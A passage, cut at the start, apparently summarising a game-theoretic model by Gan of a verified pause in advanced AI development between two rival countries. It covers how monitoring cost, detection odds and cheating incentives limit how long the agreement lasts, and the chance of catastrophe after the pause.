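which is no better than complying. As the time to respond shrinks, the same chance of detection takes more and more monitoring, until it costs more than the agreement is worth. This happens once the rival could catch up in less than 6.9 months, about 19 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. If both countries also do matched, verified safety research, the agreement lasts about 25 months.

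Cheap, fast monitoring therefore matters as much as goodwill, and negotiators would do well to limit the growth of computing power as well as training. But the scores depend on the values Gan gives to survival and control, and he says no evidence guides those values. He also assumes that cheating by the leader would take 12 months to become decisive, and that falling behind even temporarily is a strategic defeat. A chance of detection that makes cheating unattractive on average still leaves a cheat with a 68% chance of success, which few governments would accept.

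The benefit of a long pause also depends on what happens after it. If all danger ends when the first country reaches the most advanced AI, a two-year joint pause reduces the chance of catastrophe to 7%. The chance is 79% if the second country then continues its own, less safe development and still adds to the danger.
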